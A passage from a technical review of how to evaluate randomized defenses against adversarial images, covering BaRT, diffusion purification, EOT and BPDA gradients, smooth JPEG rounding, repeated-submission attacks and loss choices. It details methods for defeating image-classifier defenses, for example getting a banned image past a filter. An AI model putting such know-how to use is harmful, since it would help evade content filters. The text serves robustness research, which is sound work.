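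Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, did this for a defense that purifies images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that removes noise step by step. They tested the same 60 CIFAR-10 images in three trials. Accuracy under attack had a standard deviation of 5.36 percentage points when they judged each image by one draw, 2.55 with 30 draws and 1.67 with 50. One image out of 60 is 1.67 points, so at 50 draws the three trials differed by only an image or two. Three trials are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, but the decrease with more draws agrees with the theory. They chose 50 draws for CIFAR-10.

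Besides reducing noise, extra draws push the prediction for each image towards the label that most draws already favour, which can raise or lower accuracy. In an energy-based defense like the one from *Stochastic Security*, increasing the draws from 1 to 50 raised clean accuracy from 72.2% to 85.7% but lowered accuracy under a strong attack from 7.8% to 6.1%. When Du and colleagues used a weaker attack on the diffusion defense, extra draws raised accuracy under attack from 55.5% to 61.6%. A comparison between two attacks therefore means little unless both evaluations use the same number of draws, n.

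Averaging over many random draws stabilizes the label, but measured robustness can still be misleading if the attack is too weak. Hill and colleagues used 150 draws and reported 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Du and colleagues retrained the purifying model with smooth activation functions, which have more useful gradients. The retrained version had 49.8% accuracy under the older style of attack, but 6.1% under an attack with exact gradients.

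### Tuning the defense before attacking it

If an evaluator breaks a badly configured defense, its supporters can reply that better settings would have held. Sitawarin and colleagues faced this problem with BaRT, whose developers had not justified their choice of transformations and settings. Breaking the best version anyone can find is much stronger evidence against the whole approach, so they tuned the defense before running their final attack.

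They started with 33 candidate types of transformation, 21 from BaRT and 12 new ones such as flips, edge detection and motion blur. Each type has a probability of being on and a strength, which makes up to 66 settings. There were too many combinations to try them all, and they couldn't tune most of the settings by gradient descent because most transformations are not differentiable with respect to their parameters.

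They used Bayesian optimization, a search method for functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to choose which to try next. Each trial meant training a network with the proposed settings, attacking it, and recording its accuracy under attack. To keep the search manageable, they tuned only one number per type, either its strength or, if it had no adjustable strength, its probability of being on. They chose S and the pool of types by hand, by comparing several searches.

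Each trial also had to use little compute, so on Imagenette the search used a fifth of the training images, a shortened training run, and a 100-step attack on 200 images. A trial still took almost an hour on one graphics card. With two searches running in parallel, the researchers allowed up to 160 trials but stopped after at least 80 if the last 40 had brought no improvement. Each experiment took about two days, and they ran several, dropping transformations whose strength or probability the search had set to zero.

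The final Imagenette defense had 18 transformation types and S = 14, so each draw left out only four, apart from any that were switched off. Only seven of the 18 came from BaRT: Gaussian blur, median blur, Poisson noise, salt noise, FFT perturbation, JPEG compression and colour reduction. The defense used none of BaRT's swirl, zoom, colour-space or greyscale transformations. This makes the tuned defense a strong test of the general idea, but its accuracy under attack does not measure BaRT's.

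The search also had to account for lost accuracy on clean images. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, longer sequences generally made the defense more robust but less accurate on clean images. Sitawarin and colleagues also tested defenses that used only one group of transformations at a time. Noise injection was the most robust of these, but its accuracy was only 8.4% under attack and 80.9% on clean images. Blurring had 97.3% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack.

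"Strongest" means the strongest version this search found. With 200 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the winner of 80 or more trials probably came first partly by luck. The short attack is a bigger concern, because settings can also score well by making the gradients too noisy for a 100-step attack. That would be a serious flaw if the final defense had survived and its developers were advertising its accuracy. It matters less because a longer attack later broke the defense, although another configuration might have done better.

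Rounds and colleagues also tuned their transformations, but they searched for settings that restored the network's original label on a fixed set of adversarial images made in advance. This finds a good defense against attackers who don't know the defense exists. A white-box evaluation has to rerun the attack for every new setting, which is why the search by Sitawarin and colleagues took so much computation.

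### When has an attack succeeded?

For an ordinary classifier, an attack succeeds if the label is wrong. A random defense may label the same adversarial image correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next, so the evaluator needs a rule for such cases. Take an image that the defense gets right half the time and submit it ten times:

- Average accuracy over the ten tries gives the defense about 50% credit.
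- If one error is enough for the attacker, the defense survives about 0.1% of the time.
- If the attacker needs all ten tries to be wrong, which is the rule Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used against random resizing and padding, the defense survives 99.9% of the time.

Sitawarin and colleagues measured average accuracy. They made each adversarial image once, ran the defense on it ten times with fresh random draws, and averaged the results. They noted that counting a single error as a success might be more realistic in some settings, but did not study that criterion.

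The choice affects the reported accuracy. They also ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, against their Imagenette defense. Average accuracy on the resulting images was 85.5%, but only 77.3% of images were classified correctly throughout the whole process. For one attack on a diffusion-based defense, *Keep It Real* (2025) reports 28.1% average accuracy over the second half of the attack's steps, 21.9% at the lowest point, and an estimated worst case of 14.1%.

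Hill and colleagues object to counting a single error as a successful attack because a randomized defense can make one by chance. An attack typically checks the label after every step, so a chance error becomes more likely as the attack runs. Their own attack used 50 steps and five restarts, or about 250 checks per image. If the defense made a random error on 1% of checks, only about 8% of images would be classified correctly all 250 times, even if the attack had no effect. They therefore used 15 draws to identify a possible success and 150 new ones to confirm it.

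Du and colleagues recommend saving the adversarial images and testing them again, which lets other researchers check the result. For the energy-based defense, retesting took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a full evaluation. They applied this retesting to DiffAttack, an earlier attack on diffusion-based defenses whose developers had reported cutting accuracy to 46.9%. With 50 draws per image, Du and colleagues measured 61.6%. Their test images may have differed from the original ones, but the gap of almost 15 points suggests that some of the reported successes depended on lucky random draws.

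Other researchers worry about the opposite mistake. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing each input only once underestimates the risk from an attacker who can submit it again. *DiffBreak* makes the same point, calls a single random purification an invalid basis for classification, and proposes a majority vote over several instead.

Both sides are right about different situations. A lucky error shouldn't count when testing whether a perturbation reliably fools the defense. But if an upload filter allows unlimited attempts, one lucky error is enough to get a banned image through.

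### The persistent attacker

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) analyse an attacker who keeps submitting the same image until the defense makes a mistake. They call this weakness the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. At this stage the attacker needs only the final label, not gradients.

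Let p be the probability that the defense labels a particular image correctly on a fresh try. (This p has nothing to do with the probability of a transformation being on.) The tries are independent, so the probability that the defense is right on all N of them is

$$\underbrace{p \times p \times \cdots \times p}_{N\ \text{times}} = p^N.$$

If p = 0.95, the defense has only a 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% chance of surviving N = 20 attempts on an image, and about an 8% chance of surviving 50. A deterministic classifier has p = 0 or p = 1 for every image, so pᴺ = p and repeating an attempt gains the attacker nothing.

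The result for a whole test set of M images is the average of the individual results:

$$\text{accuracy after } N \text{ attempts} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i^{\,N}.$$

Average accuracy alone doesn't determine this number. If every image has p = 0.95, accuracy falls from 95% to 36% after 20 attempts. If the defense is always right on 95% of images and always wrong on the rest, accuracy stays at 95%. To evaluate the defense against persistent attackers, an evaluator has to record how often it fails on each image, not just the overall average.

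Clean images need the same test, because a random defense may misclassify even an unaltered photograph if someone submits it often enough. Comparing clean and attacked images at the same N shows how much the perturbation raises the chance of misclassification.

Sitawarin and colleagues say that the best attack under the one-error rule would be very different from EOT. This is only partly true for an attacker who resubmits one fixed image, because the perturbation that minimizes p also minimizes pᴺ. The best attack can still differ from EOT, because EOT maximizes the average loss rather than minimizing p. An attacker who can change the perturbation between attempts has even more options.

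More votes per prediction make persistence less useful. Suppose each draw is right 80% of the time, the wrong draws all agree with one another, and the defense takes a majority vote:

| Votes per prediction | Chance one prediction is right | Chance all 20 predictions are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1% |
| 5 | 94% | 30% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 79% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 98% |

This only works for images that most draws get right. If most draws are wrong, adding more makes the error more certain, and if they are almost evenly split, the label may still vary even with hundreds of draws. Lucas and colleagues found this limit in randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes of different sizes. Results varied less with larger votes, but even with 100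 copies per vote, repeated attempts pushed accuracy below that of a version with fixed noise.

Voting also slows the defense. BaRT takes roughly 0.3 seconds to transform an image, so 21 votes take about six seconds and 150 take about 45 seconds unless the defender runs them in parallel.

### What an evaluation has to state

Two evaluations of a random defense can give different results and both be correct, so evaluators have to state exactly what they measured. The Imagenette test by Sitawarin and colleagues shows which details are necessary.

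| Detail | Their choice |
|---|---|
| Distribution of transformations | 14 of 18 types in random order, with tuned strengths and on/off probabilities |
| Draws per prediction, n | 20 |
| Decision rule | Highest mean softmax probability |
| Perturbation budget | 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm |
| Success criterion | Average accuracy over 10 fresh runs on saved adversarial images |
| Confidence interval | 95%, from the 10 runs on 1,000 test images |

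In the table, n is the number of draws the defender uses. The attacker can use a different number to estimate gradients (the default in these experiments was 10), so an evaluation has to report both. If the success criterion allows repeated attempts, the evaluation also has to report the number of attempts, N.

What the confidence interval covers needs to be explained, because it can leave out important sources of error. Sitawarin and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 89.04 ± 0.34%. All ten runs used the same 1,000 images, so the ±0.34 covers only the defense's randomness. The choice of images adds an uncertainty of about ±1.9 percentage points. For accuracy under attack, the interval also leaves out the attack's randomness, because they generated each adversarial image only once.

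## Getting gradients through the transformations

A PGD attack needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the image the attacker submits. The network's own gradient only goes back as far as the transformed image, so the attacker has to carry it back through every transformation in the draw. If x is the submitted image and z is the image that reaches the network after S transformations, the chain rule gives

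$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top}\cdots J_S^{\top}\,\nabla_z L.$$

Each J is the Jacobian of one transformation, a table of how much every output value changes when each input value changes slightly. The evaluator has to supply something for every J, and has four options:

- Use the exact gradient, which standard machine-learning software computes from the transformation's code.
- Train a small network to imitate the transformation and use that network's gradient, as BaRT's developers did.
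- Treat the transformation as the identity on the backward pass, which drops its J from the product.
- Use exact gradients where they exist and trained networks for the rest.

The identity is also a simple form of BPDA, but Sitawarin and colleagues reserve the name for trained networks.

### The comparison on a rebuilt BaRT

Sitawarin and colleagues tested all four options on their own copy of BaRT, since the official code was unavailable. The copy applied ten transformations at a time, drawn from 25 types (26 according to their results table), and passed the transformed image to a ResNet-50 that they had trained on transformed Imagenette images. A second version left out the four types for which they had no usable gradient: two kinds of histogram equalization, contrast stretching, and a denoising method called Chambolle. The attacks differed only in the source of the gradient, and all of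 them used EOT and took 40 PGD steps of 4/255 within a perturbation limit of 16/255.

| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy, full BaRT (%) | Accuracy, differentiable types only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| BPDA (trained networks, identity for a few types) | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where available, BPDA elsewhere | 25.2 | – |
| Exact | – | 26.1 |

An evaluator who ran only the BPDA attack on full BaRT would have reported twice the accuracy that remained under the combined attack. Ignoring the transformations on the backward pass requires no training, yet it beat the trained networks by 16 points on full BaRT and 24 on the differentiable version. BaRT's developers knew about this shortcut, which NVIDIA's article calls "often good enough".

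These numbers don't correct the 36% that Raff and colleagues measured for BaRT on ImageNet, because the copy has a different set of transformations and only ten classes. But Raff and colleagues relied on trained networks of the same design when they concluded that BaRT was resilient "even after accounting for obfuscated gradients".

BPDA oddly did worse on the differentiable version, which should be easier to attack. This may be because the four missing types leave every pixel roughly where it was, so removing them makes crops and swirls more common. A draw of ten types avoids both the crop and the swirl 35% of the time in the full version but only 26% in the differentiable one. The identity attack also did worse on the differentiable version, which is consistent with this explanation because that attack ignores pixel movement.

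BPDA did better in the combined attack. A draw from the full version includes an average of 1.6 of the four types without a usable gradient, and about eight draws in nine include at least one, so most of the gradients passed through a trained network. The attack still reduced accuracy to 25.2%, slightly lower than exact gradients did on the version without those types. BPDA failed when it replaced nearly every gradient in the sequence, most of them unnecessarily, but did no visible harm when it replaced one or two. Any harm it did can't be measured, because the full version has no exact gradient for comparison.

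### Why the trained networks failed

Sitawarin and colleagues suggest four explanations. One is that the networks cannot see far enough. Each of a network's five 5×5 layers reaches two pixels in every direction, and its 3×3 layer reaches one. The most distant input pixel that can affect an output pixel is therefore

$$5\times 2 + 1\times 1 = 11 \text{ pixels away.}$$

The images are 224 pixels wide. If a crop enlarges the top-left quarter of an image to full size, the output pixel at row 200, column 200 should show what was at row 100, column 100, but the network's output there depends on nothing above row 189. Only a small square in the top-left corner, about 1% of the output, comes from pixels within the network's range. The coordinate channels don't help, because they contain a pixel's position and not the colour 100 pixels away. The network could imitate even a centred crop only if the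 crop kept at least about 90% of the image's width.

With a crop like this, the attack's gradient directions are badly wrong because the stand-in passes the gradient for output row 200 back to input pixels near row 200, which the real crop has removed.

Limited reach explains why BPDA did worse than exact gradients, but not why it did worse than the identity, which has no reach at all and sends the gradient to the same useless pixels. At least one of the other explanations must contribute to that second gap.

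The networks may have imitated the transformations poorly. The paper suggests that training stopped at a sub-optimal solution, while Sitawarin and colleagues say in workshop slides that the networks overfitted to their training images. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel, but that still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's whole budget of 16/255.

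A small error would not have guaranteed a good gradient either, although NVIDIA's article reasons that if a stand-in's output is close to the real transformation's, their gradients should be close too. Rounding a colour to eight levels changes it by at most 1/14, yet the slope of rounding is zero and the slope of the identity is 1, which is why BPDA is useful. A trained network can also have small ripples in its output. A ripple 0.01 high that repeats every 0.02 makes a slope of 1 swing between about −2 and 4, so the attack would sometimes step in the wrong direction.

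The networks were trained on untransformed photographs, but during an attack most of them receive an image that earlier transformations have already changed. A network that learned to imitate a swirl on ordinary photographs may do badly on an image that is grey, noisy and heavily compressed.

Errors in the stand-ins compound over a sequence of transformations. As a rough illustration, if each stand-in preserves 95% of the gradient's alignment with the true direction and the losses multiply, about 60% is left after ten transformations. At 80% each, about 11% is left. Using the identity as the stand-in avoids this particular problem because ten identities in a row are still the identity. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that the identity is often effective against denoising steps, and many of BaRT's blurs, noises and colour changes at least keep each pixel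 in place.

Sitawarin and colleagues did not test the four explanations separately. BaRT's developers could defeat every transformation on its own, which is evidence for the mismatch and the compounding, since both arise only in sequences. One could test this by repeating the comparison with one, two, five and ten differentiable transformations, using the exact gradient to measure how much of the damage appears at each length.

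### Smooth replacements for rounding and modulo

Some transformations have only one step that blocks the gradient. In JPEG compression, that step is rounding, which has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Before rounding, JPEG converts the colours, reduces the resolution of the colour channels, splits the image into 8×8 blocks, expresses each block as a sum of cosine waves and divides the strength of each wave by a number from a table. These earlier steps all have ordinary gradients.

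Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding with

$$\lfloor x\rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x\rceil + (x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3,$$

where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number to x. The same formula works for reducing colour depth. With eight levels, the transformation multiplies a colour value by 7, rounds it and divides by 7. A value of 0.37 becomes 2.59, which really rounds to 3 and gives 0.429. The replacement gives 3 + (−0.41)³ = 2.931, or 0.419 after the division. The output has hardly changed, but the slope is now 3 × 0.41² ≈ 0.50 instead of zero.

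The replacement's slope is zero at whole numbers, where a small change makes no difference after rounding, and rises to 0.75 halfway between them, where a small change can change the rounded value. The replacement is never more than 0.125 from the true rounded value. It still jumps from 2.125 to 2.875 at x = 2.5, but PGD takes steps of a fixed size and can cross the jump.

Sitawarin and colleagues used this formula for JPEG, colour reduction and the modulo operation, which keeps the fractional part of a number. Converting to and from hue requires modulo because hue is an angle that starts again at zero after a full circle. They subtract the nearest whole number from x and add 1 if the result is zero or negative, using the smooth rounding in place of the real one. For x = 2.7, the true answer is 0.7 and the smooth one is 2.7 − 2.973 + 1 = 0.727. This replacement probably matters less than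 the one for rounding, because ordinary modulo already has a slope of 1 except where it wraps around. Sitawarin and colleagues describe the derivatives of both operations as always zero, but that is true only of rounding.

BPDA keeps the real transformation in the forward pass. Sitawarin and colleagues instead used a smooth replacement in both the forward and backward passes, and they built it into the defense as well. The gradient is therefore exact for the defense they tested, but that defense's JPEG compression differs slightly from that of ordinary image software.

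If a defender uses real JPEG, an attack made through the smooth version must also work on the real one. Athalye and colleagues had warned that using a stand-in in both the forward and backward passes can ruin an attack. Shin and Song tested this with a ResNet-50 and 1,000 ImageNet images, making adversarial examples through the smooth version and evaluating them with TensorFlow's real JPEG encoder and decoder. The smooth version was evidently close enough for the attack to carry over. At a budget of 1/255 and JPEG quality 25, a ten-step attack that ignored the compression left 52.0% accuracy, while one that went through the smooth version left 12.9%.

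Their examples depended on the compression setting. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, an attack computed through JPEG at quality 50 reduced accuracy to 0.6% at that quality but only to 45.9% at quality 25. Combining gradients from three qualities and from a model without JPEG mostly fixed this, leaving accuracy between 1.0% and 10.6% at all four settings. BaRT picks its JPEG quality at random, so an attack on it needs to average over qualities in a similar way, as EOT does.

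*Differentiable JPEG* (2024) found that earlier differentiable versions of JPEG become inaccurate at low quality settings because they leave out some of the format's rounding and limits. Adding these improved the match to real JPEG over the best earlier version by 3.47 decibels on average, which more than halves the squared error, and by as much as 9.51 decibels under strong compression.

### Should defenses use only differentiable transformations?

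Because BPDA had proved unreliable, Sitawarin and colleagues recommended that future random-transformation defenses use only differentiable transformations. In their conference slides, they said this advice applies only until someone develops a reliable black-box attack or a reliable way to approximate gradients. They expected the restriction to make evaluation more accurate and efficient, and pointed out that defenses using differentiable transformations also work with adversarial training. On their poster, they added that researchers should study randomness and non-differentiability separately.

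Removing four non-differentiable transformation types from the copy of BaRT, as advised, hardly changed its accuracy, either on clean images or under the best attack on each version. Two of the four, contrast stretching and Chambolle denoising, could have stayed, because Sitawarin and colleagues lacked only the time to make them differentiable.

The advice makes sense for studying what randomness contributes to robustness, but the evidence doesn't support it as a general rule, because the combined attack on full BaRT worked about as well as exact gradients did on the reduced version. The comparison mainly shows that evaluators shouldn't use a trained network where an exact gradient is available. The rule also doesn't help anyone who has to evaluate a defense that depends on a non-differentiable step.

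*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) proposed one such defense. Floyd–Steinberg dithering rounds each pixel to one of a few colour levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels it hasn't processed yet, so each result depends on many earlier ones. The researchers used three levels per colour channel, followed by a Gaussian blur, in front of DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. Their strongest attack averages gradients over randomly altered copies of the image. At a budget of 3/255, it left classification accuracy at 79.6% when it didn't account for the defense. They also tried ten variants that rounded the image during the attack and used the identity gradient for the rounding, and the most effective left accuracy at 77.3%.

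Belousov and colleagues took this small drop as confirmation that the defense is robust, but their own results suggest that the attack was failing. When the attack rounded the image at every step, accuracy on the undefended model rose from 0.39% to 91.61%, and an attack that can't fool an undefended model provides little evidence that a defended one is robust. Rounding at every step to the same three levels as the defense left the defended model with 89.9% accuracy, so the attack was weaker when it copied the defense more faithfully than when it ignored the defense.

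The adaptive attack may also have left out the gradient of the blur. Blurring has an exact gradient, but the description of the attack mentions only rounding before the image enters the original attack. A defense made of the blur alone still had 67.4% accuracy under the adaptive attack. In the earlier tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, a defense made only of random blurs fell to 0% under exact gradients, though at a much larger budget. An evaluator could use the blur's exact gradient in the attack, try both the identity and a smooth replacement for the rounding, and report the lowest accuracy.

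Differentiability doesn't guarantee a reliable evaluation either. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) criticized BaRT's transformations as non-differentiable and built a random defense from four small, fully differentiable filters. They trained the filters to make the gradients through them point in different directions, which is meant to leave an attacker who averages them with "noisy and incoherent signals". Their theory covers perturbations made against one filter and tested on another. If the defense picks one of the four filters at random for each image, an attacker can average over all four exactly, without sampling noise, so an evaluation should include that attack.

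Exact gradients can also take too much computation to use. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) describes treating a diffusion model as the identity function in the backward pass, because backpropagating through the whole model takes so much time and memory. This approximation is risky because attacks that use exact gradients can find many more adversarial examples, as they did when Du and colleagues attacked a different purifying model.

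### Non-differentiability as protection in 2026

Some researchers still present a missing gradient as an advantage. *MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) defends vision transformers that save computation by discarding unimportant parts of an image. It considers attacks that alter the image to make the model keep more of these parts and do more work, rather than to change the label.

MOAT resizes the image by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1, applies a 3×3 median filter and compresses the result as a JPEG of quality 75. On DeiT-Small, a 500-step attack with a budget of 8/255 undid 60.6% of the computational savings without MOAT and 7.5% with it. The attacker knew the model and how it discards parts of the image, but did not adapt the attack to MOAT.

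Goyal and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks but don't run one. They argue that randomness and non-differentiability would make such attacks difficult, and that the rounding in JPEG would "obstruct reliable gradient propagation". Shin and Song had overcome this obstacle nine years earlier, at the same JPEG quality. In their test, with a perturbation budget of 9/255, an attack that ignored the compression produced a label chosen in advance on 25.5% of images. Computing gradients through the smooth JPEG raised this to 94.6%. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), from the same year as MOAT, applies real JPEG rounding in the forward pass and treats it as the identity in the backward pass. It does this to make perturbations that survive compression and protect photographs from deepfake tools.

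Neither result proves that MOAT would fail, because forcing a model to do extra work is a different goal from changing its label. But the gradient of JPEG doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, and the rest of the pipeline is easier to handle. Resizing has an exact gradient, and so does the median filter, which passes the gradient to whichever pixel supplied the median. The only randomness is a single scale factor within a narrow range, so EOT may need only a few draws per step. Until someone runs this attack, the 7.5% figure applies only to attackers who don't adapt to MOAT.

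## Choosing the loss and what to average

Even if every random draw gives a good gradient, the attacker must combine the draws into a single direction for each PGD step. To do this, the attacker runs the perturbed image through n draws of the defense and averages the losses, the probabilities or the raw logits. When Sitawarin and colleagues compared these options on their tuned Imagenette defense, accuracy after 800 steps ranged from 58.3% to 71.7%. However, they also changed how the attack ordered the transformations, which may account for much of the difference.

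### Three objectives

Let zᵢ be the logits on draw i, and pᵢ the probability that the softmax then gives to the correct class y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, which is near zero when the network is confidently right and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The three main candidates for the attacker to maximize are

$$H_{\text{EOT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_i, \qquad H_{\text{softmax}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big), \qquad H_{\text{linear}} = \max_{c\neq y}\bar z_c - \bar z_y,$$

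where z̄ is the average of the logits over the n draws.

H_EOT, the mean of the per-draw losses, is standard EOT. In the original EOT paper, Athalye and colleagues maximized the expected log-probability of a chosen wrong label, which is the targeted version of the same average. But in their later work on obfuscated gradients, they describe EOT as optimizing the classifier's expected output, which is closer to H_softmax. If an evaluation reports only "PGD with EOT", readers therefore can't tell which attack was run.

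H_softmax matches the decision rule of the tuned defense, which averages softmax probabilities. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, used H_softmax against randomized smoothing. They explain that maximizing H_EOT searches for an adversarial example of the underlying network that stays adversarial under the noise, while maximizing H_softmax attacks the averaged classifier. The researchers whose smoothing method they built on had tried H_EOT and found it ineffective.

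H_linear matches a defense that averages logits, so it doesn't match the tuned defense either. It was still the strongest of the three.

### A two-class illustration

The objectives treat the same draws very differently, as a made-up example with two classes shows. The margin here is the correct class's logit minus the wrong class's. On three draws the margins are 6, 6 and −2, so the network is confidently right twice and wrong once. The correct class gets probabilities of 0.998, 0.998 and 0.12, which average 0.70, so the defense still gives the right label.

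The gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the three margins' gradients. For cross-entropy on a single draw, the weight is 1 − p, which is about 0.002, 0.002 and 0.88 for the three draws. For H_softmax, the weight is proportional to p(1 − p). For H_linear, the weight is the same on every draw.

| Objective | Share of weight, first draw | Second draw | Third draw (already fooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
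| Mean of losses (standard EOT) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.4% |
| Cross-entropy of mean softmax | 2.2% | 2.2% | 95.5% |
| Linear loss on mean logits | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Standard EOT computes three gradients here but puts almost all its weight on the one from the draw that the attack has already won. Pushing the correct label's probability on that draw from 0.12 to zero would only lower the average to 0.67, and the prediction would still be correct. To change the prediction, the attacker has to lower that probability on at least one of the other two draws.

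H_softmax does little better here, but its weighting improves if the third margin later falls to −6. That margin's weight then drops to the level of the other two, because p(1 − p) is tiny at both extremes, whereas under standard EOT that weight rises to 0.998.

Sitawarin and colleagues chose logits partly to avoid vanishing gradients from the softmax. Shrinking the gradient equally on every draw doesn't affect an attack that keeps only signs, unless the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Shrinking it much more on some draws than on others does harm the attack, as in the first two rows of the table.

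They also tested cross-entropy on the mean logits, and this and the linear loss were consistently the two strongest attacks. This is unsurprising with two classes, where the gradients of the two losses differ only by a positive factor and so have the same signs, but with ten classes the gradients differ in how they combine the wrong classes. Averaging the logits before applying the loss is therefore probably more important than making the loss linear.

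An evaluator who uses the linear loss can also conclude too early that an attack has succeeded, because one extreme draw can dominate an average of logits. If three draws have margins of 6, 6 and −20, the mean margin is negative, but the tuned defense would still give the right label. The evaluator therefore has to check success with the defense's real decision rule.

### Why bias matters less than it seems

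A sampled gradient is unbiased if its average over all possible sets of draws equals the gradient of the exact objective. The standard EOT gradient is unbiased. The gradient of H_softmax is biased, because the logarithm of a sample average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true average. But with p̄ as the average probability over the n draws, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla(-\log \bar p) = -\frac{1}{\bar p}\,\nabla \bar p.$$

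The gradient of p̄ is an unbiased estimate, so all the bias comes from the positive factor 1/p̄. This factor changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so an ℓ∞ attack that keeps only the signs takes the same step with or without it.

Salman and colleagues got their strongest attacks from this biased estimate. They also tried an unbiased estimate that needs no gradient from the network. It adds Gaussian noise patterns to the image, multiplies each pattern by the probability that the network assigns to the correct class for that noisy image, and averages the results. The resulting attack was weak, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high.

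Sitawarin and colleagues describe the gradient of the linear loss as unbiased too. *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (Däubener and Fischer, 2022) adds the condition that the rival class must be fixed. If the highest-scoring wrong class is "cat" in one set of draws and "fox" in another, taking the maximum introduces some bias.

Taking the sign of the gradient from a single random draw of the transformations can move a pixel in the wrong direction on most steps. Suppose a pixel's gradient is +3 on one draw in three and −1 on the other two. The average is positive, so the attacker should raise the pixel, but an attacker who uses one draw per step will lower it two times out of three. Averaging enough draws before taking the sign fixes this. The number needed depends on how much the gradients vary.

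### Measuring how much the gradients disagree

Sitawarin and colleagues explain their results through gradient variance, using a bound from Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*. Suppose a method takes T steps to minimize a smooth, convex function, using unbiased gradients with variance of at most σ². (Here σ is a standard deviation, not the softmax.) With the best choice of step size,

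$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] \le \frac{cD^2}{T} + \frac{2D\sigma}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum and c limits how fast the gradient can change. For an attacker, the error is the gap between the loss the attack reaches and the highest loss possible. The first term would remain even with exact gradients. The second comes from noise, and halving σ reduces it as much as taking four times as many steps.

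The bound is only a rough guide to attacks because a neural network's loss is not convex, the perturbation budget restricts where the attack can go, and the attack uses the signs of gradients instead of full gradients. Without convexity, Ghadimi and Lan can bound only the size of the gradient where the method ends up, and that gradient could be small even if the loss there is far below its maximum.

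To measure the spread, Sitawarin and colleagues compute a gradient from each draw separately and keep its signs, giving a list ĝⱼ of +1s and −1s. With μ as the average of the n lists and d as the number of colour values in the image, they calculate

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{d(n-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\|\hat g_j-\mu\|_2^2, \qquad \text{cosine similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{\langle \hat g_j,\mu\rangle}{\|\hat g_j\|_2\,\|\mu\|_2}.$$

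Their third measure, sign agreement, is the share of signs in the individual gradients that match the sign of the average.

The variance is 0 if all draws agree on every pixel, and about 1 if each sign is random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The other two measures are harder to interpret because each draw is included in the average it is compared with. With ten draws of pure noise, the cosine similarity would still be about 0.32 and the sign agreement about 62%.

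Among the losses, standard EOT had the highest variance and the linear loss the lowest, which matches the order of their strength. But this measurement can't show that the loss caused the difference, because it uses one draw at a time, and H_EOT and H_softmax are the same function for a single draw. Any gap in variance between them must come from something else, such as the images at which the researchers measured it or the order of the transformations.

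### Why disagreement protects a defense

Däubener and Fischer show geometrically how disagreement between draws weakens an attack. The attacker computes a perturbation from one set of draws, and the defense classifies the image using another. If the logits change linearly with the image, the perturbation δ fails to turn the correct class y into class c when

$$\frac{\text{margin}}{\|\nabla\text{margin}\|_2\,\cos\alpha} > \|\delta\|_2,$$

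where the margin and its gradient come from the defense's draws, and α is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that lowers that margin fastest. If the angle is 90° or more, no length is enough. For example, with a margin of 3 and a gradient of length 10, a perfectly aimed perturbation needs a length of just over 0.3. With a cosine of 0.2 it needs five times as much, which may exceed the budget even though a smaller adversarial example exists.

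They tested this on networks with random weights, random dropout or random input noise. As they used more draws to compute the attack, the cosine rose and accuracy fell. They also compared two networks of the same design on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. The average gradients had similar lengths (0.52 and 0.50), but the standard deviation of the gradient was three times as high in one network as in the other (0.096 and 0.032). Under an attack of only one step, the network with noisier gradients kept 48.0% accuracy and the other kept 36.5%. The two networks were trained with different methods, so variance may not fully explain the difference in accuracy.

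Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the same kind of angle for defenses that purify images with a diffusion model. They attacked CIFAR-10 images with the random noise held fixed, then repeated the attack with different noise. The two perturbations had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08. The perturbation from a PGD attack with EOT had a similarity of 0.17 to the one from an attack that knew the noise in advance. Accuracy was 59.3% under the EOT attack and 23.7% under the attack that knew the noise.

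Liu and Wei treat the extra accuracy against attackers who don't know the noise as gradient masking. That probably overstates the attack's failure, because a white-box attacker doesn't know the draws at test time, and there may be no single perturbation that works for most of them. A low cosine similarity shows that the best perturbation changes from draw to draw, but not whether a better attack could find one that works on average.

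### What changing the loss did

Sitawarin and colleagues first varied the number of steps, with ten draws per step:

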